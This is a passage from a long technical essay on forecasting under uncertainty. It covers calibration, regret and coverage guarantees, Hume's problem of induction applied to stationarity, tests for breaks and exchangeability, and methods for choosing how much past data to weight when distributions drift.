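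A genuine tracker can also forecast badly with perfect coverage. Suppose the outcome is always 100, the target is the median, and η = 40. Starting from 110, the tracker alternates between 110 and 90 forever. Exactly half of the outcomes are at or below the forecast, but every forecast is wrong by 10. A constant forecast of 100 would have no loss, but its coverage would be 100% instead of the 50% required for a median. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) uses a similar example to show that correct coverage doesn't imply low regret.

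Low regret doesn't imply correct coverage either. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example in which the outcomes alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the forecasts of the median alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. The absolute error is always 0.1, while the best constant forecast has an average error of 0.25. But every forecast is too low, so coverage is zero.

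Swap regret, a stronger kind of regret, removes the conflict. It compares the forecaster's loss with the loss from replacing each forecast value with another throughout, such as saying 0.5 wherever the forecaster said 0.4. The forecaster in the example has high swap regret, since replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 would remove every error. Ramalingam and colleagues show that, if the outcomes are not too tightly clustered, low swap regret under pinball loss is equivalent to correct coverage within each group of rounds that share a forecast value. The cheating manager fails this test because coverage is 100% on the days with 80 doses and zero on the days with none.

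### Calibration

An older version of this idea applies to probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability used. The usual measure of calibration error takes each probability p, multiplies the number of rounds with that forecast by the gap between p and the event's actual frequency in those rounds, and adds up the results.

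A forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can drive the average calibration error to zero on any sequence, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998. Without randomness, an opponent who knows the method can choose rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and dry weather otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. An opponent who doesn't know the random draw can't contradict every forecast this way.

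Calibration takes longer to achieve than low regret. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) reviews the known rates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total calibration error of the best explicit methods over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), so the average error shrinks like T^(−1/3). At that rate, cutting the average error tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds, versus a hundred times as many for the average regret of exponential weights. If the chance of rain is the same every day, the total error grows only like √T.

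Liu and colleagues connect the two cases with a method that doesn't require the number or timing of structural breaks as inputs. If the breaks divide the process into W stationary stretches, with independent outcomes and a constant probability within each, the method's total calibration error is of order √(WT). Over a million rounds, this is about 1,000 with no breaks and 2,000 with three, compared with 10,000 in the worst case, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage disappears at about 100 stretches.

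A second bound covers drift. It depends on C, the sum over all rounds of the distance between each round's true probability and the median of those probabilities. The error is of order √T + (TC)^(1/3). If the true probability differs from the median by an average of 0.1 percentage points over a million rounds, C is 1,000 and the error is of order 2,000. In 2026, Huang and colleagues independently found a similar bound for stationary stretches. These results give a forecaster a smaller error bound when the true probabilities are nearly stationary, even if the forecaster doesn't know that they are.

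A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, forecasting 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025), recalibrating real forecasts of epidemics and energy improved calibration significantly, but pinball loss stayed about the same or fell only slightly.

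### One forecast for many losses

Calibration lets people with different losses use the same forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on many days, and it rains on 20% of them. A café loses 3 if rain falls on an open terrace and 1 if it closes the terrace on a dry day. Its average loss on these days is 0.6 if it keeps the terrace open and 0.8 if it closes it, so it should keep it open. A farmer loses 9 if rain falls on uncovered hay and 1 for covering it needlessly. The farmer should cover the hay, because the average loss is then 0.8 instead of 1.8. Both can treat the 20% as if it were the true probability, and neither could have done better by always taking the other action on those days.

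Liu and colleagues note that low calibration error, measured by squaring the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, gives low swap regret to every user whose loss belongs to a broad class. The forecaster doesn't have to know who the users are. This relaxes Gneiting's requirement that the loss be stated beforehand, but only for forecasters who can publish probabilities.

Users may not need full calibration. U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires only that each user have low regret against the best single action over all rounds, whatever the user's loss. A forecaster can keep this total regret to order √T, whereas no method can guarantee a total calibration error below order T^0.54 on every sequence. The café would then know that it did about as well as if it had always opened or always closed, but not that it acted correctly on the days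 with a 20% forecast.

Omniprediction sets a more ambitious standard. The forecaster sees other information, such as air pressure, before each forecast. For any loss in a chosen family, the same forecasts should let every user do about as well as the best rule in a chosen class, where each rule turns that information into actions. The guarantee again depends on what the forecasts are compared with, which here is the chosen class of rules.

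For a quantity such as demand, users with different cost ratios need different quantiles. Running a separate tracker for each level can put the 60% quantile below the 50% quantile, and Ding and colleagues found such crossings in an average of 87% of rounds on US COVID-19 forecasts. Sorting the forecasts before publication can break the coverage guarantee, because the trackers are still updated using the unsorted forecasts. Ding and colleagues' method also publishes the forecasts in the right order, but it updates each tracker according to whether the published forecast covered the outcome, which keeps the guarantee at every level.

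### A single event

None of these methods can learn anything before the first outcome. In a single round, the exponential weights method stops at step 2, so its forecast is the plain average of the rivals' forecasts. A few enormous answers can dominate that average, as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

If one rival names 2030, another names 2050 and the loss is absolute error, the safest forecast is 2040, which can still lose 10 years more than the better rival. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap. Coverage is no easier to guarantee. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani note that, with no assumptions about the data, guaranteeing coverage at one particular time would take an infinitely wide interval.

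Revising a forecast doesn't add rounds. Someone who updates the predicted date of a law's passage every month for five years makes 60 forecasts, but until the law passes, they learn only that any predicted dates already past were too early. Ding and colleagues allow for delayed outcomes, but with a weaker guarantee. One term inside the square root of their bound is multiplied by 2D + 1, where D is the number of further forecasts made before an outcome arrives. For weekly forecasts made four weeks ahead, D is 3 and the factor is 7. If the outcome arrives only when the forecasting ends, the tracker never adjusts.

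The forecaster can run any of these methods on questions that have already resolved, such as the passage dates of earlier laws. The regret bound covers only those earlier laws. Using the result to forecast the next law requires the same assumption as weighting experts by their past accuracy.

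## What stationarity means and whether it can be defended

Anyone who weights experts by their record, or orders stock based on last year's sales, assumes that the next outcome will come from much the same process as the earlier ones. The usual way to make this precise is to assume that the process is stationary. This assumption has several versions, some stronger than others, and different forecasts need different ones.

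### From weak stationarity to ergodicity

Strict stationarity requires every joint probability to stay the same when shifted in time. Weak stationarity requires only that the mean and variance stay constant and that the covariance between two values depends only on how far apart they are in time. Suppose a quantity has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 on even days, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability on odd days. If the days are independent, the process is weakly stationary but not strictly stationary. A forecaster with squared loss can ignore the difference, because the mean is always 0. The difference matters under pinball loss at the 90% level, because the 90% quantile is 1.28 on even days and 1 on odd days.

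Strict stationarity implies weak stationarity when the variance is finite. Independent draws from a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom have infinite variance, so they are strictly stationary but not weakly stationary.

Many series have no constant mean but change in a stable way. A random walk adds an independent random step each year, so its changes are stationary although its level isn't. Other series are stationary around a trend, meaning they keep returning to the same rising or falling line. Suppose the sales of two products both grow by an average of 1 unit a year. One product's sales vary around a fixed line with a standard deviation of 1, and the other's follow a random walk whose yearly steps have a standard deviation of 1. For a forecast 25 years ahead, the error has a standard deviation of 1 for the first product and 5 for the second, even if the forecaster knows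 the growth rate exactly.

Exchangeability is stronger than strict stationarity. Suppose that rainy and dry days are equally common, and that each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.9. The sequence rain, rain, dry, dry has probability 4.05%, while rain, dry, rain, dry has probability 0.05%. These probabilities don't depend on the date, so the weather is stationary. But reordering the days changes the probability, so they are not exchangeable.

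A process is ergodic if averages over one long record converge to the process's expectations. Even exchangeable observations can fail this condition. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. Before the draw, every toss has a 50% chance of heads, and reordering a sequence of tosses doesn't change its probability. But the share of heads will converge to 90% or 10%, depending on the coin drawn, rather than to the expected 50%.

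### What stationarity provides

If a process is stationary and ergodic, the average past loss of any fixed forecast x converges to its expected loss, provided that the expected loss is finite:

(1/n) × sum over t of L(x, y(t)) → E[L(x, Y)]

The forecaster can therefore calculate the average loss each candidate x would have produced on past data and choose the x with the lowest, without specifying a distribution. Under pinball loss, this x is the corresponding quantile of the past data. If today's value helps to predict tomorrow's, the forecaster can average the loss only over past days that followed a day like today.

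A lack of ergodicity is often harmless. Someone who will keep tossing the same coin needs to know that coin's chance of heads, which they can estimate from the record. Non-ergodicity causes problems when the record comes from one coin and the forecast is for another coin drawn from the bag.

The convergence can also be slow. In the weather example, the share of rainy days over 900 days is about as variable as the share of heads in 100 coin tosses. If each day matched the previous one with probability 0.99, the share over 900 days would be about as variable as the share of heads in only nine tosses.

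### The sceptical argument

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any inference from past cases to future ones. Applied to forecasting, his doubt leads to an argument with three premises:

1. Past data can guide a forecast only if something about the process stays constant.
2. Past data cannot show, without circularity, that it will stay constant.
3. No test has power against a break that has not happened yet.

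If all three are true, no record justifies a forecast by itself, however long it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. Logic can't establish that the future will resemble the past, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it.

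### Does something have to stay constant?

Suppose a forecaster tries to assume nothing by treating every possible sequence of yearly successes and failures as equally likely. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is still one half, because the two ways of continuing the sequence are equally likely. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 72 for the same record, but only because it assumes that the chance of success is the same every year. The "no-free-lunch" theorems of machine learning generalise this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if all sequences are equally likely, no learning algorithm does better on average than random guessing.

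An example from Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Sample Polylogarithmic Regret Bound for Nonstationary Online Linear Programming*, has only two possible sequences of orders. Orders arrive one at a time, and a seller with enough stock for a quarter of them has to accept or reject each one immediately. In the stable case, the value of every order is uniform between 0 and 1. In the other case, the values follow that distribution for the first half of the orders and are uniform between 2 and 3 for the second half. The seller doesn't know which case applies.

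With 1,000 orders and stock for 250, the best plan in the stable case is to fill about 125 orders from each half, which earns about 219. If the values jump, the best plan is to fill none of the early orders, which earns about 688. The early orders look the same in both cases, so the seller has to treat them the same way. Following the stable plan loses about 219 if the values jump, and holding back all the stock until the second half loses about 31 if they don't. The best compromise fills about 16 early orders and loses about 24 in either case. Xu and colleagues show that, whatever method the seller uses, the loss in at least one of the cases grows in proportion to the number of orders, so a longer record doesn't reduce the loss per order.

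A forecaster at the halfway point also can't tell from past values whether the process is stable or about to jump. Under squared loss, the best forecast of the next value is 0.5 if the process is stable and 2.5 if it is about to jump. The minimax-regret forecast is 1.5, which has a regret of 1 in either case, however many values the forecaster has seen.

Some restriction on change is therefore unavoidable, but it doesn't have to be stationarity. Xu and colleagues also consider a seller who starts with one sample order for each place in the queue, drawn from the same distribution as the real order there. If the distributions change smoothly and meet some technical conditions, the seller's total loss over n orders grows no faster than (log n)². The process can change a great deal, as long as the seller has some information about how it changes.

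The restriction also has to be specific. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" predicts that the next ones will be blue. The sequence that jumps at the halfway point is a numerical version of grue. Similarly, a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far shouldn't expect to be under 40 on all the rest. Someone who assumes that the future will be like the past still has to choose in which respects.

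### A circle or a regress

A forecaster might answer Hume that assuming stability has usually worked, but this uses induction to justify induction. The philosopher Wesley Salmon showed that such arguments prove little, because a similar one supports counter-induction, the rule of expecting whatever has usually happened not to happen next. Counter-induction has usually failed, so by its own rule we should expect it to succeed next time.

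Some philosophers accept that using induction to defend induction is circular. They argue that nobody can justify deduction without using deduction either, and that an inductive defence at least checks that a person's beliefs fit together. This may be enough for someone who already trusts induction in general, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between two particular assumptions, such as constant sales and constant growth in sales.

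Elliott Sober's more useful objection to Hume is that, although every inference from past data requires some assumption about the world, they need not all require the same one. A bakery that uses last year's sales to forecast this year's assumes, among other things, that no rival will open next door. It can check this against planning applications if it assumes that builders apply for permission, and it can check that assumption by asking the council.

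This replaces the circle with a regress, since each assumption needs another induction to support it, as *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out. Philosophers disagree about whether a regress is any better. John Norton argues that it ends harmlessly. The regress is an improvement for forecasters, because the evidence for stability can come from outside the series and may be much better than anything in it.

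### What a test can find in one record

The premise about future breaks is correct, because if nothing foreshadows a break, today's data have the same distribution whether or not the break comes tomorrow. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore raise an alarm 5% of the time in both cases. Tests can only check whether the process has been stable so far, and even that is hard to establish.

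The standard tests for economic series use a model in which each value is φ times the previous value plus a random shock. If φ is between 0 and 1, the effects of each shock fade and the process can be stationary. If φ is exactly 1, which economists call a unit root, the process is a random walk. The null hypothesis is a unit root in the Dickey–Fuller test and stationarity in the KPSS test. With annual data and a φ of 0.98, a shock takes about 34 years to fade by half, so 50 years of data can easily fail to reject either hypothesis. *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (Shen and Wirjanto, 2015) adds that unit roots belong to linear models with finite-variance shocks, so these tests often don't suit the general question of whether a process is stationary.

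Break tests look for a date when the mean or another feature changed. One common method keeps a running total of deviations from the overall average, which forms a large peak or trough if the mean has shifted. But stationary processes with long memory, whose correlations die away slowly, also spend long stretches above or below their average. The hydrologist Harold Hurst found this kind of persistence in river records in the 1950s. According to *A brief history of long memory* (2014), Vít Klemeš showed in 1974 that non-stationarity could also explain Hurst's finding, and doubted that mathematics could settle the question with certainty for any historical series.

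*On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* (2006) offers a test between the two explanations. Its simplest version compares a short-memory process that has one shift in its mean with a long-memory process, so the user has to assume that one of the two is true. In general, testing one set of assumptions requires another set as the alternative, as *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) points out.

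Without such restrictions, even unlimited data may not be enough. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the data come from a single stationary ergodic process, or from one such process up to some date and another afterwards. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes* (2008) shows that if the forecaster knows a change occurred, they can estimate its date more and more accurately as the record grows. But no test can reliably determine whether a change occurred, even for yes-or-no data.

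A sine wave illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that a quantity follows a wave with a period of 400 years:

x(t) = sin(2πt/400 + φ)

Here φ is the phase, the point in the cycle at which the record starts. If every phase is equally likely, every year has the same distribution and the process is strictly stationary. A 100-year record covers a quarter of the cycle, so it has a one in four chance of rising throughout and the same chance of falling throughout. Someone who rejects stationarity whenever a 100-year record rises throughout would therefore be wrong about this process a quarter of the time.

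The mistake can cause a large forecast error. At its steepest, the wave climbs from −0.71 to 0.71 in a century, almost in a straight line. Extending that line for another century gives a forecast of 2.1, but the wave peaks at 1 and is back at 0.71 by then.

To reject stationarity on such a record, the forecaster needs outside evidence that rules out cycles and dependence lasting longer than the record. By contrast, Shen and Wirjanto note that a series that rises forever has probability zero under any stationary process.

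### Betting against exchangeability

Exchangeability is easier to test than stationarity. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews a method that treats the test as a gamble:

1. When an observation arrives, score how strange it is compared with all the observations so far.
2. Find the rank of its score. If the observations are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely.
3. Before the next observation, place a fair bet on its rank, using any pattern in the earlier ranks.
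4. Multiply the gambler's capital by the payoff, and repeat.

If the data are exchangeable, no betting strategy has an expected profit. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses Ville's inequality, which implies that the gambler's capital then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. This limit holds even if the gambler checks the capital after every observation.

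Suppose larger values count as stranger, and a bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the next value is in the stranger half and by 0.5 if it isn't. When the seller's order values jump from below 1 to above 2, every new value is at first in the stranger half, so 12 observations are enough to multiply the capital by 100. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.75. After 100 observations without a change, the gambler typically has less than a millionth of the original capital and needs 47 observations after the jump to reach the threshold of 100 times the original.

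Vovk therefore also considers alarms that go off when the capital has risen far enough above its lowest point. With the same 100-fold threshold, such an alarm needs only about 12 observations after the jump. But it will eventually go off even if nothing changes, so users can only limit how often false alarms occur.

These tests can be powerful on real data. Vovk applied one to records of absences at a Brazilian courier company from 2007 to 2010 and found decisive evidence that they were not independent draws from a single distribution. A company could respond to such a result by investigating or by refitting a forecasting model.

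But it would not prove that the process had changed. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) uses a related score, which compares the record's probability under models in which neighbouring observations are dependent to its highest probability under an exchangeable model. This score would grow rapidly for the persistent weather, even though that weather is stationary. A forecaster can't use a test of exchangeability to distinguish a break from ordinary dependence without already knowing that one of them is absent.

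### Judging that the order doesn't matter

De Finetti responded to Hume by no longer treating stability as a fact that needs proof. He saw exchangeability as the forecaster's judgment about what is relevant. He proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence to be exchangeable must forecast as if the outcomes were drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, with a prior over the possible distributions. The forecaster then learns from past frequencies without needing to believe that a constant chance exists.

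This explains why people who make the judgment should use past data, but not why they should make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future, but formalising the assumption doesn't justify it.

Complete confidence in exchangeability is also dangerous. Suppose that 100 failures come first and then 100 successes. Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 50% chance of success, because only the totals count. A forecaster who had initially given a one-in-a-million probability to a single break at an unknown date, with a new unknown chance of success after it, would now forecast about 99%. Treating exchangeability as very probable is much safer than treating it as certain, and the forecasts are almost as good if exchangeability holds.

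### Using the best method available

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but still saw a reason to use induction. His rule was to forecast that the frequency observed so far will continue. If the frequency converges to a limit, the rule will eventually find it. If there is no limit, Reichenbach argued, then no method can succeed, so nothing is lost by trying. He compared this to operating on a patient when nothing else could help.

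The claim that sequences without a limit can't be forecast is false. If one failure is followed by two successes, four failures, eight successes and so on, the share of successes swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who notices the pattern can forecast every outcome. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg considers this kind of case the most destructive objection to Reichenbach. Another problem is that infinitely many rules converge to the same limit, including some that give absurd forecasts for the first million rounds. And if a wrong forecast leads to a much larger loss than making no commitment, the possibility that induction might work isn't a sufficient reason to act on it.

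Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, defends a version of the argument that applies induction to methods instead of events. Meta-induction combines the available methods using exponential weights. The regret bound for these weights keeps the average loss close to that of the best method on any sequence, so this step doesn't assume any uniformity in nature. The other step is the observation that methods that extrapolate from data have so far done far better than clairvoyance or guesswork, so meta-induction now gives more weight to those methods.

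Sterkenburg suggests that this may be as close as anyone can get to justifying induction, but argues that it justifies following the inductive methods only for now. If they started to fail, meta-induction would shift weight to other methods. The guarantee is also relative to the pool of methods, which is a serious weakness when a break may be coming. Suppose one forecaster expects the order values to stay between 0 and 1 and another expects them to jump at the halfway point. They have made identical forecasts throughout the first half, so they have equal weights, and meta-induction forecasts 1.5 for the next value. Adding eight more forecasters who expect the jump would raise the forecast to 2.3. Past success gives no reason to prefer the forecaster who expects stability, because all ten have the same record.

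Schurz tries to derive exchangeability from meta-induction. He proposes running many forecasting contests on the same kind of event, varying the order of the events and the gap between the data and the forecast. The competing methods must include one that extrapolates the observed frequency and others that always give one outcome a high probability. If the chance of an event will jump from 10% to 90% in 50 rounds' time, the method that always gives the event a high probability does well in contests with longer gaps, which reveals the change. Schurz argues that if the combined forecast is instead nearly the same whatever the order of the events, the forecaster can treat them as exchangeable.

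The contests can use past events if nobody used those events to design the methods. For ice ages, this allows gaps of around 100,000 years. Schurz acknowledges that the argument supports only generalisations over periods that such contests can assess. The argument also can't rule out an unprecedented change, since no contest on past events would contain one.

### Knowing the mechanism

Knowledge of how a process works can show what would make it change, which a track record can't do. Schurz contrasts the decay of caesium-137, half of which is gone after about 30 years, with the rule that ravens are black. Physicists regard the decay rate as a law that no intervention can break. Ravens' colour depends on genes that could change, so a careful biologist might trust the rule for the next thousand years but not forever. Most business and policy forecasts rest on generalisations like the one about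 ravens, and many of these are much less durable.

A sceptic can reply that the physics also comes from past data, and that a law that expires tonight would fit every measurement just as well. The philosopher John Foster answers that a law with an expiry date would be more mysterious than one without, and so a worse explanation. His answer also assumes that better explanations are more likely to be true. That is easy to accept for caesium but harder for bread sales, because people's habits do change, and explaining the change doesn't require a new law of nature.

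The mechanism can also be a reason to expect a break. If new infections rise 10% every week, a test on the first ten weeks may find a stable growth rate, but growth must slow once most people are immune. No test on the early data could detect this break, but a forecaster who understands how infection spreads can expect it without one.

### Looking for constancy at a higher level

When a series is clearly not stationary, its changes may be. If they aren't, the forecaster can take the changes in those changes, and *Quantifying Non-Stationarity with Information Theory* (2021) describes repeating this until the result is stationary. The procedure is flexible, but each step makes distant forecasts less certain. In the sales example, the error 25 years ahead had a standard deviation of 1 around a fixed trend and 5 for a random walk. It rises to 74 if the yearly growth itself follows a random walk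 with steps of standard deviation 1.

Whether a process can be treated as stationary depends on the horizon of the forecast. *Studies in Astronomical Time Series Analysis* (2020) gives the example of pulsars, rotating stars that are among the steadiest objects in astronomy. Their rotation slows over long periods and occasionally jumps, so a forecaster can treat it as constant over one night but not over a million years. It is often more useful to ask whether a process is likely to change enough within the horizon to alter the forecast than to ask whether it is stationary.

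Breaks can also be part of a stable pattern. A series whose level jumps at random times is stationary if the breaks come at a constant rate and each new level comes from the same distribution. If a 100-year record contains two breaks, then under Laplace's assumptions the chance of at least one break in the next ten years is 25%. This helps a planner decide how much stock to keep in reserve, even if nobody knows what the next break will be.

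Two breaks are little evidence about the size of the next one, though, and the rate of breaks could also change. A forecaster who can't defend a constant rate can make a weaker assumption, such as a limit on how far the distribution moves from one period to the next. In the seller's case, the limit would have to be tight enough to exclude a jump in the mean from 0.5 to 2.5.

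## How much of the past to use when the distribution drifts

A forecaster who assumes some limit on how fast the distribution changes still has to decide how much past data to use. Recent observations are more relevant, but using only those leaves fewer observations to average out the noise.

### The best window for a moving mean

Suppose a shop's weekly sales have a mean that moves by at most ρ a week, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Under squared loss, the best forecast is next week's mean, which the shop estimates by averaging its sales over the last n weeks.

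The noise contributes σ²/n to the expected squared error. The drift does most harm if the mean moves by ρ in the same direction every week. The weeks in the window are on average (n + 1)/2 weeks older than the week to be forecast, so the forecast lags the mean by about ρn/2. Adding the squared lag to the noise gives

σ²/n + ρ²n²/4

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best window:

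n = (2σ²/ρ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, this is about nine weeks. The table uses the exact lag, ρ(n + 1)/2.

| Weeks averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 1.65 |

A shop that averages 50 weeks does worse than one that looks only at last week. But next week's noise adds another 1 to every row, so missing the best window by a few weeks makes the sales forecast only a little less accurate.

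At the best window, the squared error is about 1.19 × σ^(4/3) × ρ^(2/3). The typical error is the square root of this, so it is proportional to the cube root of ρ, and halving it requires the drift to be eight times slower. The best window is then four times as long, which halves the error from noise. The lag also halves, because the mean moves at an eighth of the speed over four times as many weeks.

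The best window is different if the weekly changes tend to cancel out. Suppose the mean follows a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of ρ. The squared error is then about σ²/n + ρ²n/3, and the best window is √3 × σ/ρ. With the same numbers, the shop should average about 35 weeks, and its squared error falls to 0.06. The typical size of a weekly change is therefore not enough to choose a window.

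### Discounting old data

Exponential smoothing uses every observation but gives each one less weight as it ages. The latest week gets weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. The shop only has to store its last forecast and move it a fraction α of the way towards each new observation.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2026) compares weighting schemes by the average age of the data and the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted observations that would have the same variance. For exponential smoothing on a long record, the average age is 1/α and the effective sample size is 2/α − 1. With α = 0.2, these are 5 weeks and 9 observations, the same as for a nine-week window, so both methods have an expected error of 0.174 in the shop's case.

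Triangular weights, which fall in equal steps to zero, do slightly better. If the shop weights the last 12 weeks in the proportions 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, its squared error is 0.161. Keehan and colleagues prove that, for steadily accumulating drift and some other patterns, well-tuned triangular weights are at least as good as a window or exponential smoothing. By their criterion, these weights also achieve at least 98% of the best possible value.

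The shop should use just last week's data only if ρ is at least as large as σ, meaning that the mean can move in a week by at least the typical size of the noise. If the drift is slower, giving some weight to the week before last reduces the error from noise by more than it increases the error from lag.

### Robust optimisation with drifting data

Keehan and colleagues developed their weights for minimax decisions over an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the weighted record. They assume that the distribution moves by at most ρ per period, so an observation k periods old came from a distribution within kρ of the next period's distribution. They choose the weights that give the strongest guarantee that the set contains the next period's distribution.

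For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the best weight on an observation k periods old is proportional to ε/ρ − k, or zero if that is negative. If ε is three times ρ, the last two observations get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If ε is more than ρ but at most twice ρ, the latest observation gets all the weight. A forecaster who wants a small ambiguity set under fast drift can therefore use only one observation, and the guarantee may be very weak.

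The paper also covers how large the radius ε must be to contain the next distribution with a given probability. For moderate drift, the required radius grows with the cube root of ρ, as the shop's error did. Above a certain rate of drift, the proof puts all the weight on the latest observation, and the radius grows in proportion to ρ. But with the proof's constants and 95% confidence, that rate is more than four times the range of possible outcomes. No distribution can move that far, so this part of the result has little practical use.

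Keehan and colleagues tested the method using 100 past observations from a simulated retailer whose 1,000 customers gradually changed what they bought. Running short of an item cost three to nine times as much as having one left over. Weighting all the data equally was best when customers' habits barely changed. With at least moderate drift, the robust method with weights was best, and for ten products its costs were about 11% to 15% lower than those of exponential smoothing. Triangular weights did about equally well.

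Smoothing in this comparison had no protection against a worst case, so the saving doesn't come from better weights alone. The experiment used a Wasserstein distance based on squared movements, under which a larger radius also raises the order when shortages cost more than leftovers.

### After a sudden break

In 2007, the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that some data from before a structural break can still be useful after it. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, report that Pesaran and Timmermann proposed either choosing one window by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from fitting, or combining forecasts from several windows.

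Suppose the shop's mean sales changed by 0.5 ten weeks ago, σ = 1, and there are 100 weeks of data from before the change. Averaging the ten weeks since the change gives an expected squared error of 0.100. Adding the last three weeks before the change lowers the error to 0.090, but adding all 100 earlier weeks raises it to 0.216. The bias is proportional to the share of old data and is squared in the error, so a small share adds little. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, find the same effect in their error bounds for regression models.

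The shop can reduce the error to 0.072 by averaging the two periods separately and giving the older average a weight of 28%. But this weight depends on the size of the break. If the mean had changed by 2, the same weight would give an error of 0.36, compared with 0.10 for ignoring the old data. A forecaster who can't estimate the size of the break therefore risks losing far more by using the old data than they could gain.

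Some breaks also do more damage than others. The economist David Hendry, who worked on this with Michael Clements, argued that the main cause of forecast failure in economics is the location shift, a sudden change in a series' long-run mean. Consider a series that closes half of the gap to its mean μ each period, apart from noise with a standard deviation of 1:

y(t+1) = μ + 0.5 × (y(t) − μ) + noise

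If μ rises from 0 to 4 and the forecaster keeps using 0, the forecasts will be too low by 2 on average. If the 0.5 changes to 0.8 instead, the forecasts become less accurate, but the errors still average zero.

Hendry's remedies don't require an explanation of the shift. Differencing means modelling changes instead of levels. Subtracting each period's equation from the next removes μ and leaves a forecast of

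y(t) + 0.5 × (y(t) − y(t−1))

Intercept correction keeps the old model but adds its latest error to the next forecast. In this example, the two remedies give the same forecast. Neither can predict the shift, but their forecasts are right on average starting in the period after it.

Both remedies add variance, because the latest error includes noise that then enters the next forecast. The expected squared error is 2 with either remedy, whether or not the mean has shifted. Without a remedy, it is 1 before the shift and 5 after it. Adding the average of the last four errors instead gives an expected squared error of 1.25, but takes four periods to adjust fully. These remedies are worth using when shifts are large relative to the noise, but they make forecasts worse in a stable period.

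### Letting the data choose the window

The window formula requires ρ, which the shop is unlikely to know. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, avoid estimating it. Applied to an average, their rule works as follows:

1. Start with the latest observation alone, so that r = 1.
2. Compare the average of the last r observations with the average of the last 2r.
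3. If the difference is below a threshold proportional to 1/√r, double r and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and use the last r observations.

In the shop's case, with steady drift, the two averages differ by ρr/2 apart from noise. This difference grows with r while the threshold shrinks, and the two are equal at a window proportional to ρ^(−2/3), as in the formula. With a threshold of σ/√r, the rule would typically stop at 16 weeks, for a squared error of 0.24. With 2σ/√r, it would typically stop at 32 weeks, for an error of 0.71, about four times the minimum. But with no drift, the lower threshold would stop the search by mistake at about 16% of comparisons, against 0.5% for the higher one.

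Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the rule's error is within a constant factor of the best bound that any window could achieve. If the distribution isn't changing, the rule does almost as well as using all the data. The constants are large, though (the proof multiplies the noise term by 21), so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for predicting its size.

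Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare losses instead of averages, so their method also works for pinball loss:

1. For each candidate window, find the forecast that would have had the lowest average loss over that window.
2. Test this forecast on every shorter window, by comparing its average loss there with that of the shorter window's own best forecast.
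3. Reject the longer window if its forecast is worse by more than a threshold in any of these tests.
4. Use the longest window that survives.

The procedure is summarised as "expansion until proven guilty". Comparing losses has the advantage of ignoring changes in the distribution that don't affect the forecast. For example, a clinic that needs the 80% quantile has no reason to discard old data just because its quiet days have become quieter.

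Huang and Wang applied their adaptive method to nurse staffing, using data on visits to New York City emergency departments. Relying on data from more than six months earlier cost twice as much as using only the previous week. Their method reduced costs by 3% to 64%, depending on the alternative.

### An application to financial risk

Li and colleagues choose the thresholds by resampling. They sample with replacement from the observations in a window and find the best forecast for that sample. They measure how much worse this forecast is on the original observations than the window's own best forecast. After repeating this hundreds of times, they set the threshold at the 90% quantile of the differences. If neighbouring observations are dependent, they resample blocks of consecutive observations.

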